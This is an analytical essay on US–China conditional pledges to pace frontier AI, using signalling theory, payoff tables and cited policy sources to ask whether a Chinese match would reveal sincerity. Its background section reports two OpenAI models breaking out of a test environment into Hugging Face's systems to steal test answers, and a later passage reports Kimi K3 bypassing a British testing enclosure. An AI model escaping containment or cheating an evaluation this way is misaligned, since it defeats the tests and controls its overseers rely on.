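# Whether matching a conditional AI pledge reveals a sincere counterpart

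## Conditional AI pledges and the question they raise

A conditional pledge is a promise to accept a stated limit if the other side accepts a corresponding one. Between the United States and China, the limit would apply to frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time and the work of building their successors. For example, the United States might offer to cap the computing power its companies use to train new models, or to restrict how far they use AI to automate AI research, if China imposes the same rule on its own companies.

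Suppose Washington makes the offer and Beijing accepts. One American official takes this as evidence that China's leaders also fear unrestrained development and would like both countries to hold back. A colleague replies that a Chinese government planning to cheat would also have accepted, perhaps more quickly. Both officials can see that China accepted, but they want to know its government's type, the term in signalling theory for preferences that outsiders cannot observe directly.

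### A bargain between two bakers

Two bakers on one street open seven days a week. Both would be happier if neither opened on Sundays, but neither will close alone, because the other would take the Sunday trade. One makes a conditional pledge to close on Sundays if the other does. The other matches the pledge by accepting it, either in words, by saying "agreed", or in conduct, by staying closed on Sunday.

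She does not know his type. He may be sincere, which here means that he would rather have both shops closed than be the only one open. He may be a cheater, who agrees and then sells bread through the back door. Or he may be a temporary complier: his oven is broken, so Sundays are worth little to him until spring, and he plans to reopen once it works. Any of these men would say "agreed". It is mimicry when a cheater or a temporary complier says it to pass for a sincere man.

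His "agreed" is cheap talk, a statement that requires him to give up almost nothing whether or not it is true. A costly signal is an act that can be worth doing for one type of person but not another because of what each must give up or risk. Suppose he gives the landlord a month's rent as a deposit, which he loses if anyone catches him trading on a Sunday. A man who intends to stay closed expects to get the money back. A man who plans to trade through the back door must weigh his Sunday takings against the risk of losing the deposit. If he is sincere, the deposit also helps with reassurance, which means convincing his rival that he does not intend to exploit her.

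However, the deposit works only if somebody verifies compliance by checking the back door. It also won't expose the man with the broken oven if the landlord returns the money in March. Expense alone doesn't help either. A baker who repainted his shop at ruinous cost would tell his neighbour nothing about Sundays, since a cheater gets just as much use out of fresh paint.

Governments have their own versions of the deposit. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as those that would bring the sender political, reputational or monetary losses if it backed down, and sorts them by when and how the costs arise. A government can tie its hands by making a public commitment before an audience. It can sink costs at the start, for example by building large facilities for testing AI models. It can take on instalment costs, such as continuing verification of its AI systems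 or accounting for the chips in its data centres. It can also take on an upfront cost that it recovers over time through its own later actions, for example by investing in models that are easier to interpret. An observer still has to ask which kinds of government would find a given signal worth its cost, since a government that intends to race also has uses for a testing facility.

Suppose that before asking her rival anything, the first baker put the chance that he was sincere at one in two. This is her prior belief. To revise it, she needs the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable his response is from a sincere rival than from an insincere one. If nine in ten bakers of either kind would say "agreed", the ratio is 1 and her belief should stay at one in two. If nine in ten sincere bakers would put down the deposit but only three in ten insincere ones would, the ratio is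 3 and her belief should rise to three in four. A neighbour who started at one in ten would reach only one in four on the same evidence. So the two officials in Washington may both be reasoning correctly, but from different priors or different estimates of how many insincere governments would have matched.

### Why the question is live

American policy already depends on a guess about how China would respond to a proposed AI pause. On 8 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom the administration had chosen to lead its AI talks with Beijing, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). He was speaking at a Breitbart News event in Washington, where he also said that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", according to The Straits Times'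 *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. A week later, House Speaker Mike Johnson also rejected a moratorium, saying it would give China the competitive edge.

Many of the people building AI want the option that Bessent ruled out. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They were concerned about AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control the results. The letter followed an incident in which two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the test's answers.

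The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Their reason was that every company and every country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally, according to the full text reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. One signatory, Dean Ball of OpenAI, thought that a commitment by the United States and China would be enough to begin with. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, as did Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman. It had more than 1,300 signatures by the time he endorsed it, according to *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition* (Gottheimer, 2026).

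Before the AI talks planned for September, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, proposed that American officials brief their Chinese counterparts on the Hugging Face incident, take questions, and "outright ask" whether China was open to developing mechanisms for pacing. It acknowledged that critics expect bad faith from Beijing and doubt that anyone could monitor or enforce a deal, but it saw little downside in engaging.

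That is fair about asking, since a question commits the United States to nothing. But a yes would be just as non-binding, so it would give the critics no reason to change their minds. A conditional pledge goes further because it names a limit that each side would then have to observe. The two governments have not got that far. In September they agreed to hold a dialogue and open a channel for AI incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but neither measure restrains development or comes with verification, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). In November, Bessent was still urging Americans to "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China, even as he promoted the dialogue (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and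 competition*, 2026).

### What an offer would test

Bessent's remark could mean that China would not pause if the United States paused alone. That is plausible, and Bessent plainly thinks the United States should not pause alone either. The remark could also mean that China would not pause even if the United States offered to pause on the condition that China did too. Making such an offer would test this second claim. The Center for American Progress noted that Bessent's refusal assumes China will not cooperate, so Chinese cooperation might change his view, though the think tank conceded that it might not.

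A refusal from Beijing would support Bessent's position, but less than it seems to, because China might want mutual restraint and still dislike the terms. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not sign a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Beijing might also doubt the Americans' sincerity, which is no easier to judge from there than China's is from Washington. When Amodei called in September for a slower pace of development, he also urged tighter curbs on Chinese developers. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*, an editorial in the state-owned China Daily called the American push "self-serving", but it also favoured cooperation where neither country could manage the consequences alone. Qi (2026), in the state-run Global Times article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is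 not real conflict*, cited experts who went further and read both sides of the American debate as a plan to contain China.

If Beijing accepted, the prediction that it would refuse would be wrong, and the question would become why it accepted. Bessent had offered an explanation months earlier, in May, when he told CNBC that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails only because the United States led in AI (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). If he is right, Chinese interest could fade as the gap closes, as a temporary complier's would. But a sincere government that was behind might be interested for the same reason, because it has the most to fear from what the leader builds next. The American lead therefore explains why Beijing would negotiate without showing what it would do after catching up.

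Chinese documents leave similar room for doubt. On 14 September a Chinese standards body released an updated AI safety framework that names the danger of AI improving itself, which Amodei and the letter's signatories had also raised. Yet the framework is guidance, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, and gives no independent evaluator an enforceable right to watch a model in training. The framework is some evidence that Chinese officials have thought about the risk, but weaker evidence that they would give anything up to reduce it.

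### The two possible errors

Washington can trust a government that will exploit its restraint, or it can turn away one that would have kept the bargain.

If its trust were misplaced, the United States would lose some or all of its lead. Chinese models are about six months behind the best American ones, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, put the gap at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". If American companies worked at half their usual pace for a year while Chinese companies carried on at full speed, the United States would lose six months, roughly the whole gap. Bessent says that nothing else would matter if China pulled away, so for him hardly any gain from cooperation could justify that risk.

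The arithmetic assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress, but it probably does. Chinese developers learn from American models and methods, partly through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China trails by six to seven months and would trail by 13 to 14 if it could not follow the Americans so closely. An American slowdown would therefore slow Chinese developers too, by giving them less to copy. On this analysis, limits on American computing power or on automated research would erase much of the American lead but probably not all of it, and longer delays before release might leave the true gap unchanged.

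ChinaTalk's analysis is about the United States slowing down alone, but a country whose partner cheats from the first day is in the same position. The analysis therefore gives a rough estimate of the harm from misplaced trust, which looks serious but not obviously fatal. That estimate would be too low, however, if the Americans took a long time to discover the fraud, because they would not know to change course as a country that had knowingly slowed down alone could. A temporary complier would do its damage later. It would keep the pledge while it was behind, build up whatever the pledge did not cover, and leave when it chose.

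Turning away a sincere government does a different kind of harm. Both countries keep racing, and both run the risk that the letter's signatories described, that AI development will outpace anyone's ability to understand or control it. They also lose time, which the Center for American Progress says efforts to control AI need more than chips, energy or money. The value of that time depends on how likely a loss of control is and on what researchers would do with the extra months, and nobody has measured either. People who think the danger is remote will see a missed bargain as a small loss.

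Refusing a sincere offer by mistake is also hard to notice. Any rival, sincere or not, would race ahead after being refused, but the government that refused takes this as proof that it was right. If it had instead trusted a cheater, it would have some chance of finding out, even if only when the rival unveiled a model it had promised not to build.

How confident Washington should be before it accepts a match depends on how much it would lose by trusting an insincere government (L) and how much it would gain from a bargain with a sincere one (G), both measured against having no deal. Accepting is the better choice when the probability of sincerity is greater than L/(L + G). An official who thinks L is four times as large as G should want more than 80 per cent confidence, while one who thinks they are equal needs only a little more than 50 per cent. The baker's three in four would be enough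 for the second official but not for the first, even though they assess her rival the same way.

Verification lowers the threshold by making L smaller, since a cheater caught early has gained little. Wagman (2026) builds on this point in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, arguing that restraint makes sense for each country only if it is confident that the other faces limits too, and that shared warning signs with enforceable brakes could supply that confidence even if the two governments never trust each other.

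## What it would mean for Beijing to be sincere

As with the baker, Beijing's sincerity depends on one preference. Beijing is sincere if, were the United States to hold back its AI companies, China's government would rather hold back its own than let them run ahead. Washington needs this definition before it can estimate how likely Beijing is to be sincere.

### Two ways to rank four outcomes

Suppose that each government either restrains its AI companies or lets them race. Beijing can rank the four possible outcomes from 4, the best, to 1, the worst. In an assurance game, it likes mutual restraint best:

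| Beijing's ranking | Washington restrains | Washington races |
|---|---|---|
| **Beijing restrains** | 4 | 1 |
| **Beijing races** | 3 | 2 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, it likes racing alone best:

| Beijing's ranking | Washington restrains | Washington races |
|---|---|---|
| **Beijing restrains** | 3 | 1 |
| **Beijing races** | 4 | 2 |

Only the left-hand column differs. Game theorists also call the assurance game a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer if they all stay at their posts, though any of them may leave to chase a hare. Each hunter prefers a share of the deer to a hare but worries that someone else will leave first.

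A government with the first ranking wants to hold back if Washington does and to race if Washington races, so its choice depends on what it expects Washington to do. Suppose the ranks also measure how much Beijing values each outcome, and Beijing sees a 40 per cent chance that Washington will hold back. Restraint then has an average value of 2.2 (0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1) and racing has 2.4 (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 2), so Beijing will race even though it likes mutual restraint best. It would hold back if it put the chance above 50 per cent. Racing is therefore weak evidence that China is insincere, at least while Beijing has little reason to expect American restraint.

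A government with the second ranking does better by racing, whatever Washington does. But it also prefers mutual restraint (3) to a race between the two (2), so its diplomats could truthfully say that they would prefer an agreement to a race, as a sincere government's diplomats could. It might even keep an agreement if inspectors would catch a breach at once and Washington would then resume racing, because Beijing could then get only 3 or 2, not 4. It would still be insincere in the sense that matters here, because it would hold back only as long as the inspections lasted.

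### Three types of government

The sincere government has the first ranking and expects to keep it after China catches up with the United States. The cheater has the second ranking and thinks it can get its favourite outcome by secretly breaking the pledge.

The temporary complier is harder to classify because its preferences depend on its position in the race. While China is behind, a breach would gain it little and would free the Americans to pull further ahead, so it prefers to keep the pledge. It expects to prefer racing alone once it has caught up, and plans to abandon the pledge then. Until then, inspectors could search every Chinese data centre and find no violation, because China would still be complying.

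These are simplified characters, since real governments change their minds and Chinese ministries disagree with one another.

### Fearing AI

A government can believe that AI might escape human control and still want only its rival to stop, if it trusts its own laboratories more than the other country's. The Center for American Progress suspects that the Chinese Communist Party is close to this position. In its view, Party leaders probably think they have Chinese laboratories under control and see the greatest danger in an American company that rushes out a model under pressure from competitors and investors. That belief would give Beijing a reason to talk, as the think tank says, but no reason to restrain itself.

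When the United States holds back, Beijing prefers to do the same only if the harm it expects from its own laboratories racing is greater than what it expects to gain by racing alone. The danger from American laboratories doesn't enter this comparison, because they are holding back in both cases. So fear of OpenAI could make Beijing more eager to obtain an American pledge without making it any more likely to keep its own. Fear of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, would give Beijing a reason to keep its pledge.

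H has an upper limit too. If Beijing expected more harm from its own laboratories than from falling behind, it would stop without asking for anything in return. The sincere government in the first table fears its own AI enough to give up a chance to lead, but not enough to let the Americans lead unopposed.

H could also be something less than catastrophe. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes a Hangzhou court ruling against a company for dismissing a worker whose job AI could largely do, and connects such cases to the Party's concern for social stability. A government that thought extinction unlikely might still welcome a mutual limit that slowed such disruption. It would then be sincere without sharing the fears of American safety researchers.

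Chinese officials seem to worry about their own country's AI systems. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, three Chinese agencies issued a policy in May 2026 that treats "operational loss of control" as a security risk for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The policy requires developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by their agents. The worry has some basis, since researchers found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had bypassed a British government testing enclosure.

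All this suggests that H is above zero, though it may still be small. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the risks that American companies were debating. He said that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to feel those risks (The Korea Times, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, 2026). Xu does not make national policy, but an official who shared his view could take the danger seriously and still conclude that China should go faster.

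### Liking America, and controlling companies

Hostility is also a bad guide to sincerity. In September 2026, the state-run Global Times accused Anthropic of following a "Cold War playbook" in its calls for an AI slowdown, and a foreign ministry spokesman complained of "fearmongering", CNA reported. A government could say both of these things and still prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome. A Party leadership that regards the United States as an enemy would be sincere even if its only reason for wanting a mutual limit were that uncontrolled AI might bring down the Party. Friendliness doesn't establish sincerity either, because a government could value American trade and tourism but value a lead in AI more.

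Hostility does still matter if it leads Chinese leaders to see every American proposal as an attempt to contain them, because they will then doubt that Washington means to hold back. In an assurance game, that doubt is enough to make them race, so each side would have to reassure the other.

Beijing might also sincerely intend to keep the limit and still fail to stop a Chinese company from breaking it. The Korea Times cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China. Washington would struggle to tell whether a company had disobeyed Beijing or Beijing had lied.

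Beijing has shown that it can make companies wait. In 2023, Chinese developers delayed their chatbots for months while regulators finished the rules for them, according to CNA. More recently, the commerce ministry reportedly discussed export controls on AI models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, though the Washington think tank FDD (2026) pointed out that such controls are hard to apply to openly published models.

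Strong control doesn't prove good intentions either, because a state that can halt its companies' public projects can also run a secret one. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that Beijing kept its nuclear and satellite programmes highly classified in their early years, and that Mao's government built secret cities to hide defence industry from foreign spies. It also reports that nobody has a high-confidence estimate of how much computing power China has for AI. The Chinese state's capability would therefore make it a better partner if it were sincere, but would also make any cheating more dangerous.

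### What Xi has said

In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, delivered at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi (2026) called for laws, technical monitoring and emergency systems that would keep AI "always under human control". He wanted governments to keep refining their measures to "forestall loss of control". He also opposed stretching the idea of national security too far in AI, a familiar Chinese complaint about American export controls.

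Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, wrote in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that the speech contained Xi's first known reference to loss of control over AI in particular. But she doubted that this was enough to show that Chinese leaders share Western safety researchers' worry about AI systems whose goals diverge from those of their makers. In Chinese policy, she explained, "control" can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

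One ChinaTalk writer was more suspicious and thought the speech might be meant to manage foreigners. He compared it to Xi's 2017 address to the World Economic Forum, which presented China as a counterweight to American tariffs shortly before Beijing began using economic coercion against South Korea, Japan and Australia.

That suspicion is reasonable about a speech to an international audience, but it explains less well what Xi told his own officials. In January, he had warned a study session of Party leaders that the new technology must not "spiral out of control", according to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026). State media published the remark, so foreigners could read it too, and Arcesati thinks it was about future technologies in general. A better answer to the sceptic is a framework that Chinese regulators oversaw in September 2024, which CNA says warned that a future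 AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The framework came nearly two years before the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, when no American pledge was on offer, so its warning can't have been an attempt to win one.

So at least some people in the Chinese system probably have this fear. It is less clear how far the leadership shares it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) treats the framework's second edition as a guide to how technical experts and policy advisers understand the risks, but advisers do not decide whether to accept a pledge. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, a state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that a very advanced AI might escape control but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. One speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that people involved in Chinese policymaking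 told him in September 2025 that safety was on the agenda but that they did not yet know what they thought about it. If the leadership was also undecided, Beijing had not yet formed the preference that Washington was trying to guess.

### What "loss of control" means

According to the Center for American Progress, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has noted that the Chinese have many definitions of "loss of control". Tsinghua University CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) similarly found no established definition of the term as applied to AI in Chinese writing. It proposed that loss of control means either that a system fails to pursue the goals people intended or that people can no longer oversee it and intervene.

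An American safety researcher could accept that definition. But the glossary also includes a usage from the official framework in which what escapes control is knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, which terrorists could obtain from an AI model. A government worried about terrorists could filter what models say and restrict who uses them while its companies trained bigger models as fast as before. It would have more reason to limit the training if it feared the models themselves. If Xi mostly had terrorists in mind, he could have been sincere throughout his speech and still have no interest in a pledge to slow down.

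### The Party's interest in staying in power

The Center for American Progress bases its case for Chinese self-interest on regime survival. The Party has gone to great lengths to suppress threats to its rule, and a rogue AI that caused nationwide chaos would be one. This argument has the advantage of requiring no Chinese goodwill, but it leaves out the Party leaders' stake in AI's success. According to the Jamestown Foundation (2025), they see the spread of AI through the economy as a way to sustain their political legitimacy, and they pursue frontier breakthroughs so that China has sovereign control of general intelligence. The wish to stay in power therefore raises both H and A, and Washington cannot infer from it which is larger.

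Chinese plans show that A is large. The Jamestown Foundation found that in 2025 officials tied frontier models to industrial policy, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. This ambition makes sincerity somewhat less likely, because Beijing would give up more in a bargain. But even a sincere Chinese government would plan to compete for as long as it expected the Americans to do so, and Washington also wants to lead. The ambition is therefore not proof that Beijing could never be sincere, though some Americans would take it that way.

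### The case from Tsinghua

Chinese scholars who favour cooperation usually argue that China and the United States face shared dangers. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), for example, Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, proposes that the two countries work together against terrorists and criminals who misuse AI, compare methods for testing models, and warn each other about accidents. She expects competition to continue and concedes that Beijing has yet to set out a clear public agenda for the talks.

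Xiao's proposals would be useful, but both countries could adopt all of them and go on racing. In her undated essay *Beyond the AI Race*, she says the key is to separate the governance of risks from the competition over capabilities. A conditional pledge to slow development ties the two together, because each side would have to give up some capability to reduce a risk. Her work is good evidence that influential Chinese scholars see common interests with the United States, but much weaker evidence that they, let alone the government, would choose mutual restraint over a lead.

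The same problem affects the many official statements in favour of cooperation. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), compiled by an American institute that campaigns for an international halt to the most advanced AI, traces Chinese willingness to engage back to at least 2017. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that the diplomat Wang Yi said in October that the two countries had a joint responsibility to keep AI under human control. Critics quoted by ChinaFile say that Beijing has a long history of dissembling in arms control and will use the talks as cover for complaints about export controls. A long run of consistent statements makes it less likely that Beijing invented its interest for the present talks. But a government with either ranking would prefer an agreement to a race, so it would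 have had reason to make those statements.

### Interest in safety as China catches up

If Beijing cares about guardrails only because it is behind, as Bessent suggested in May, its interest should fade as Chinese models improve. So far its interest seems to have grown instead. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, writes in DigiChina that Chinese decision makers gave the safety of the underlying models a low priority when those models lagged and have paid it more attention as they approached the frontier.

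This is only weak evidence against the idea that Beijing is a temporary complier, because a temporary complier would change its behaviour only after catching up, and China has not caught up yet. Lu also suggests a commercial reason for the new tone, which is that Chinese leaders want to reassure foreign customers and governments, whose choices will affect who leads in AI. Better models might make Chinese officials more afraid of their own laboratories, but they would also make winning the race more rewarding. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, found that Chinese policy since 2017 has moved in cycles between control and growth as Beijing's view of its technological and economic position changed. China's current preferences may therefore not last once it catches up.

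Beijing's conduct would be more informative than its statements, but its record is mixed. In 2023 it delayed Chinese chatbots by months when American rivals already had products on the market, and it asked for no American concession in return. That was real restraint, though it applied to the release of chatbots and not to the development of dangerous models. In July 2026, by contrast, Moonshot announced Kimi K3 while Xi was in Shanghai calling for stronger safeguards, and one of ChinaTalk's writers saw no sign that officials had examined the model closely first. The Americans were not holding back in either case, so neither shows what Beijing would do if they were.

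## When a match separates sincere from insincere governments

Once both countries had accepted a pledge, Washington could watch how Beijing behaved under American restraint. What Washington could learn from the match itself depends on which types of government would have been willing to match. The economist Michael Spence introduced the method for working this out in 1973, using education as his example.

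### What an employer learns from a degree

Spence imagined workers who know how productive they are and employers who don't. Any worker can claim to be talented at an interview. Econlib's *Michael Spence* explains that, as Spence showed, a productive worker may therefore have good reason to get a formal education as a signal of his productivity. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) says Spence assumed that education did nothing to make workers more productive. Any effect on wages therefore had to come from what the degree revealed.

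Suppose employers pay graduates 10 more than everyone else. Studying costs a productive worker 6 in fees and effort, but it costs a less productive worker 14 because he has to work much harder to pass. The productive worker would gain 4 by studying and the other would lose 4, so only the productive one enrols. Employers who assume that graduates are productive are therefore right, and nobody has a reason to act differently. This is a separating equilibrium, a stable outcome in which different types act differently and so reveal their types. If the course became so easy that it cost everyone 6, both workers would enrol, producing a pooling equilibrium in which the degree reveals nothing about a worker's type.

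An act therefore separates types when it benefits the type that the observer hopes to find, on balance, and harms the others. For a conditional pledge, a sincere government must do better by matching than by refusing, while a cheater and a temporary complier must do worse. Terms that every type would accept, or that none would, fail this test.

In Spence's model, employers pay every graduate the same wage, so only the cost of studying can separate more productive workers from less productive ones. Beijing's reward for matching the pledge, however, would be American restraint, which may be worth more to a government that means to exploit it than to a sincere one.

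### Three governments and one offer

The numbers below are invented. They measure each government's gains and losses on one scale, where refusing the pledge is worth 0 to all three types.

| Type of government | Value of American restraint | Cost of matching | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Cheater | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Temporary complier | 8 | 2 | 6 |

The sincere government loses 4 because it actually restrains its companies, giving up revenue and military uses it wanted. It could avoid most of this loss by cheating, but American restraint would then be worth less to it, because its own laboratories would keep taking the risks it wanted both countries to avoid.

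The cheater values American restraint at 8 because it can use the time to overtake the United States. It loses only 1 by making the speeches, publishing the rules and closing the facilities that make it look compliant. It would lose 9 by actually complying, so it would refuse a pledge it had to keep. The temporary complier also values American restraint at 8, but it loses only 2 by keeping the pledge because it gives up little while it is behind.

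All three governments match, so Washington learns nothing about which one it faces. Suppose its officials then ask Beijing to prove its good faith by dismantling a data centre, which would reduce any government's net gain by 3. The sincere government's net gain would fall from 2 to −1, so it would refuse. The cheater would still gain 4 and the temporary complier 3, so both would accept, and a match would prove that Beijing was insincere.

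No other level of burden works better. The sincere government refuses to match if the burden is above 2, while the temporary complier keeps matching up to 6 and the cheater up to 7. A burden that is the same for everyone reduces every government's net gain equally, so the government with the least to gain drops out first. The sincere government can be the last one still matching only if it had the most to gain to begin with.

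If the cheater's net gain were 1, perhaps because keeping up appearances reduced its payoff by 7, adding a burden of 1.5 to matching would deter it and leave the sincere government 0.5 ahead. Washington could then conclude from a match that the other government was not a cheater. That government could still be a temporary complier, which would be 4.5 ahead after bearing the same burden.

### American restraint also rewards mimicry

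If the United States makes a conditional pledge, Beijing could match it just to secure American restraint. That restraint makes the bargain worthwhile for a sincere government, but it also gives an insincere one a reason to pretend. By contrast, nobody could explain Beijing's chatbot delays of 2023 as a way of winning American concessions.

The United States can't solve this by withholding its own restraint, because the sincere government in the example would then lose 4 by matching, and would refuse. Changing the amount of restraint doesn't help either. If the United States offered half as much, and its value to each government halved too, the sincere government would lose 1 by matching, while the cheater would gain 3 and the temporary complier 2. If it offered twice as much for the same Chinese limit, the sincere government would gain 8, but the cheater would gain 15 and the temporary complier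 14.

A better prize would be worth less to a cheater than to a sincere government. But of everything on offer, an American slowdown is both what a sincere government wants most and what a racing government can exploit most.

*Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) discusses another option, for a declining state dealing with a rising one. The declining state can adopt some limited containment whatever the other does, so that a hostile rival gains less by posing as a friend. Washington might, for instance, keep its chip export controls whether or not Beijing matched. That would reduce what an insincere government gains by matching, but it could also reduce what a sincere one gains, and the sincere government in the example has a margin of only 2.

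### A proof that sunk costs fail

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, reach a similar result without choosing specific numbers, which suggests that the example doesn't fail merely because of the numbers chosen for it. They consider a United States that is about to gain an overwhelming military advantage from AI, and a rival that may attack first to prevent it. The rival doesn't know whether the American government is restrained and would leave the advantage unused, or aggressive and would use it to crush other countries. The United States can try to reassure the rival by incurring a sunk cost, which it bears immediately and cannot recover whatever it does later.

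In a separating equilibrium, a restrained United States would pay, an aggressive one would not, and the rival would attack only if it saw no payment. Patell and Guest prove that no such equilibrium exists in their model.

Suppose that either kind of American government would lose 5 in a war, and that an aggressive one would gain 3 by exploiting its advantage. The restrained government will sacrifice up to 5 to avoid the war. The aggressive government will sacrifice up to 8, because it avoids the war and also gets to exploit its advantage later. Any sacrifice large enough to deter the aggressive government would therefore also deter the restrained one. This is true however small the gain from exploitation, since any gain makes the aggressive government willing to sacrifice more.

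Patell and Guest also try a version in which an aggressive government would be worse off if it left its advantage unused, perhaps because the rival might then catch up. Sunk costs still fail, because an aggressive government that had escaped attack would then use its advantage.

The proof depends on war being equally bad for both kinds of government. If the restrained government would lose 10 from war and the aggressive one 5, the first would give up as much as 10 and the second as much as 8, so requiring a sacrifice of 9 would separate them. Sunk costs fail as signals when the insincere type has more to gain from being trusted. Patell and Guest think this is normal when a country expects to dominate.

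### Turning the model round

Their signaller is the United States, but here China would send the signal and Washington would decide whether to believe it. If Washington doubted the signal, it would presumably keep racing rather than attack.

This changes what a sincere government stands to gain. In Patell and Guest's model, a restrained government gains only safety from attack when it is trusted. A sincere Chinese government would get mutual restraint, the outcome it likes best. If it were frightened enough of an uncontrolled race, it might value American restraint at 12 instead of 6. Its net gain would then be 8, compared with 7 for the cheater and 6 for the temporary complier, so only the sincere government would match at a sunk cost of 7.5.

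Under the proof, then, a Chinese sacrifice can reveal sincerity only if a sincere Beijing would want the bargain more than an insincere one. An American official should take a match that requires a large sacrifice seriously if they think a sincere Chinese leadership would be terrified of losing control of AI, but not if they think it would be only mildly worried. There is little public evidence about how strong that fear would be, since it is hard to tell even whether Chinese leaders have it.

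Patell and Guest also assume that the signaller is certain to gain its advantage. China is behind, so a Chinese government that complied only temporarily would have to catch up before it had much to exploit. If it thought it had only an even chance of catching up, it would value the opportunity perhaps half as much and would give up less to keep it open.

Punishment might also work better against China. Patell and Guest worry that losing its reputation or its foreign assets would hardly matter to a country with an overwhelming advantage. But if China broke a pledge after catching up with the United States, it would still face a rival able to start racing again.

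The aggressive government in their model resembles the temporary complier, but none of its governments resembles the cheater. Exploitation in the model comes late and in the open, whereas a cheater would start exploiting the other side secretly on the first day. Inspection therefore matters here in a way that it does not in their proof.

### Four kinds of cost

A sunk cost is a poor way to separate sincere governments from insincere ones because it falls equally on both, though other costs may not. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) contrasts sunk costs, such as the expense of mobilising troops, with tied hands, where voters later punish a leader who breaks a public commitment.

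Quek noticed that these costs differ in two ways at once, in when the government pays and in whether the payment depends on what it does afterwards. Two options on each count make the four kinds of cost that CSET lists, of which Fearon had named two. Applied to an AI pledge, with illustrations invented for the purpose, they look like this:

| | The same whatever the government does later | Depends on what the government does later |
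|---|---|---|
| **Falls due now** | Sunk cost: dismantling a data centre | Reducible cost: a deposit that comes back if the government keeps the pledge |
| **Falls due later** | Instalment cost: annual payments for monitoring that it cannot cancel | Tying hands: a penalty for breaking the pledge |

The costs in the right-hand column, which would include the baker's deposit, distinguish governments better because they can be higher for one that breaks the pledge than for one that keeps it. If the cheater in the earlier example expected to lose 8 in penalties, its net gain of 7 would become a loss of 1, while the sincere government would still gain 2. As with the deposit, though, this works only if somebody checks for breaches and the penalty still applies when a temporary complier leaves.

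These costs still don't guarantee separation. In Patell and Guest's model, instalment costs fail for the same reason as sunk costs. Penalties and deposits separate the two types only in the special case where an aggressive government would rather fight an early war than leave its advantage unused. Outside that case, a large enough penalty leads both types to keep their word, which may be a good outcome but doesn't show which type a government is. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clearing up the confusion between commitment, which changes what a government will do, and signalling, which shows what it already wanted.

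Real measures usually combine several kinds of cost. In Quek's example of an American nuclear base in an allied country, construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an instalment cost. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) shows that mobilising troops sinks costs and also ties hands, because the troops improve the chances of winning and so make fighting more attractive. An AI testing centre would combine sunk and instalment costs, since a government must pay to build it and then to staff it every year.

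People's responses to these costs don't always match what the theory would recommend. In 2017, Quek ran experiments with 1,707 American adults, who read about a country threatening war over a piece of territory. For each kind of cost, he told participants that the threat's cost was 0, 2 or 10, where 10 was extremely costly, and asked how likely the country was to carry it out. With sunk, instalment and tied-hands costs, a cost of 2 made the threat no more believable than a cost of 0, but a cost of 10 made it much more believable. Only reducible costs made the threat more believable at both 2 and 10.

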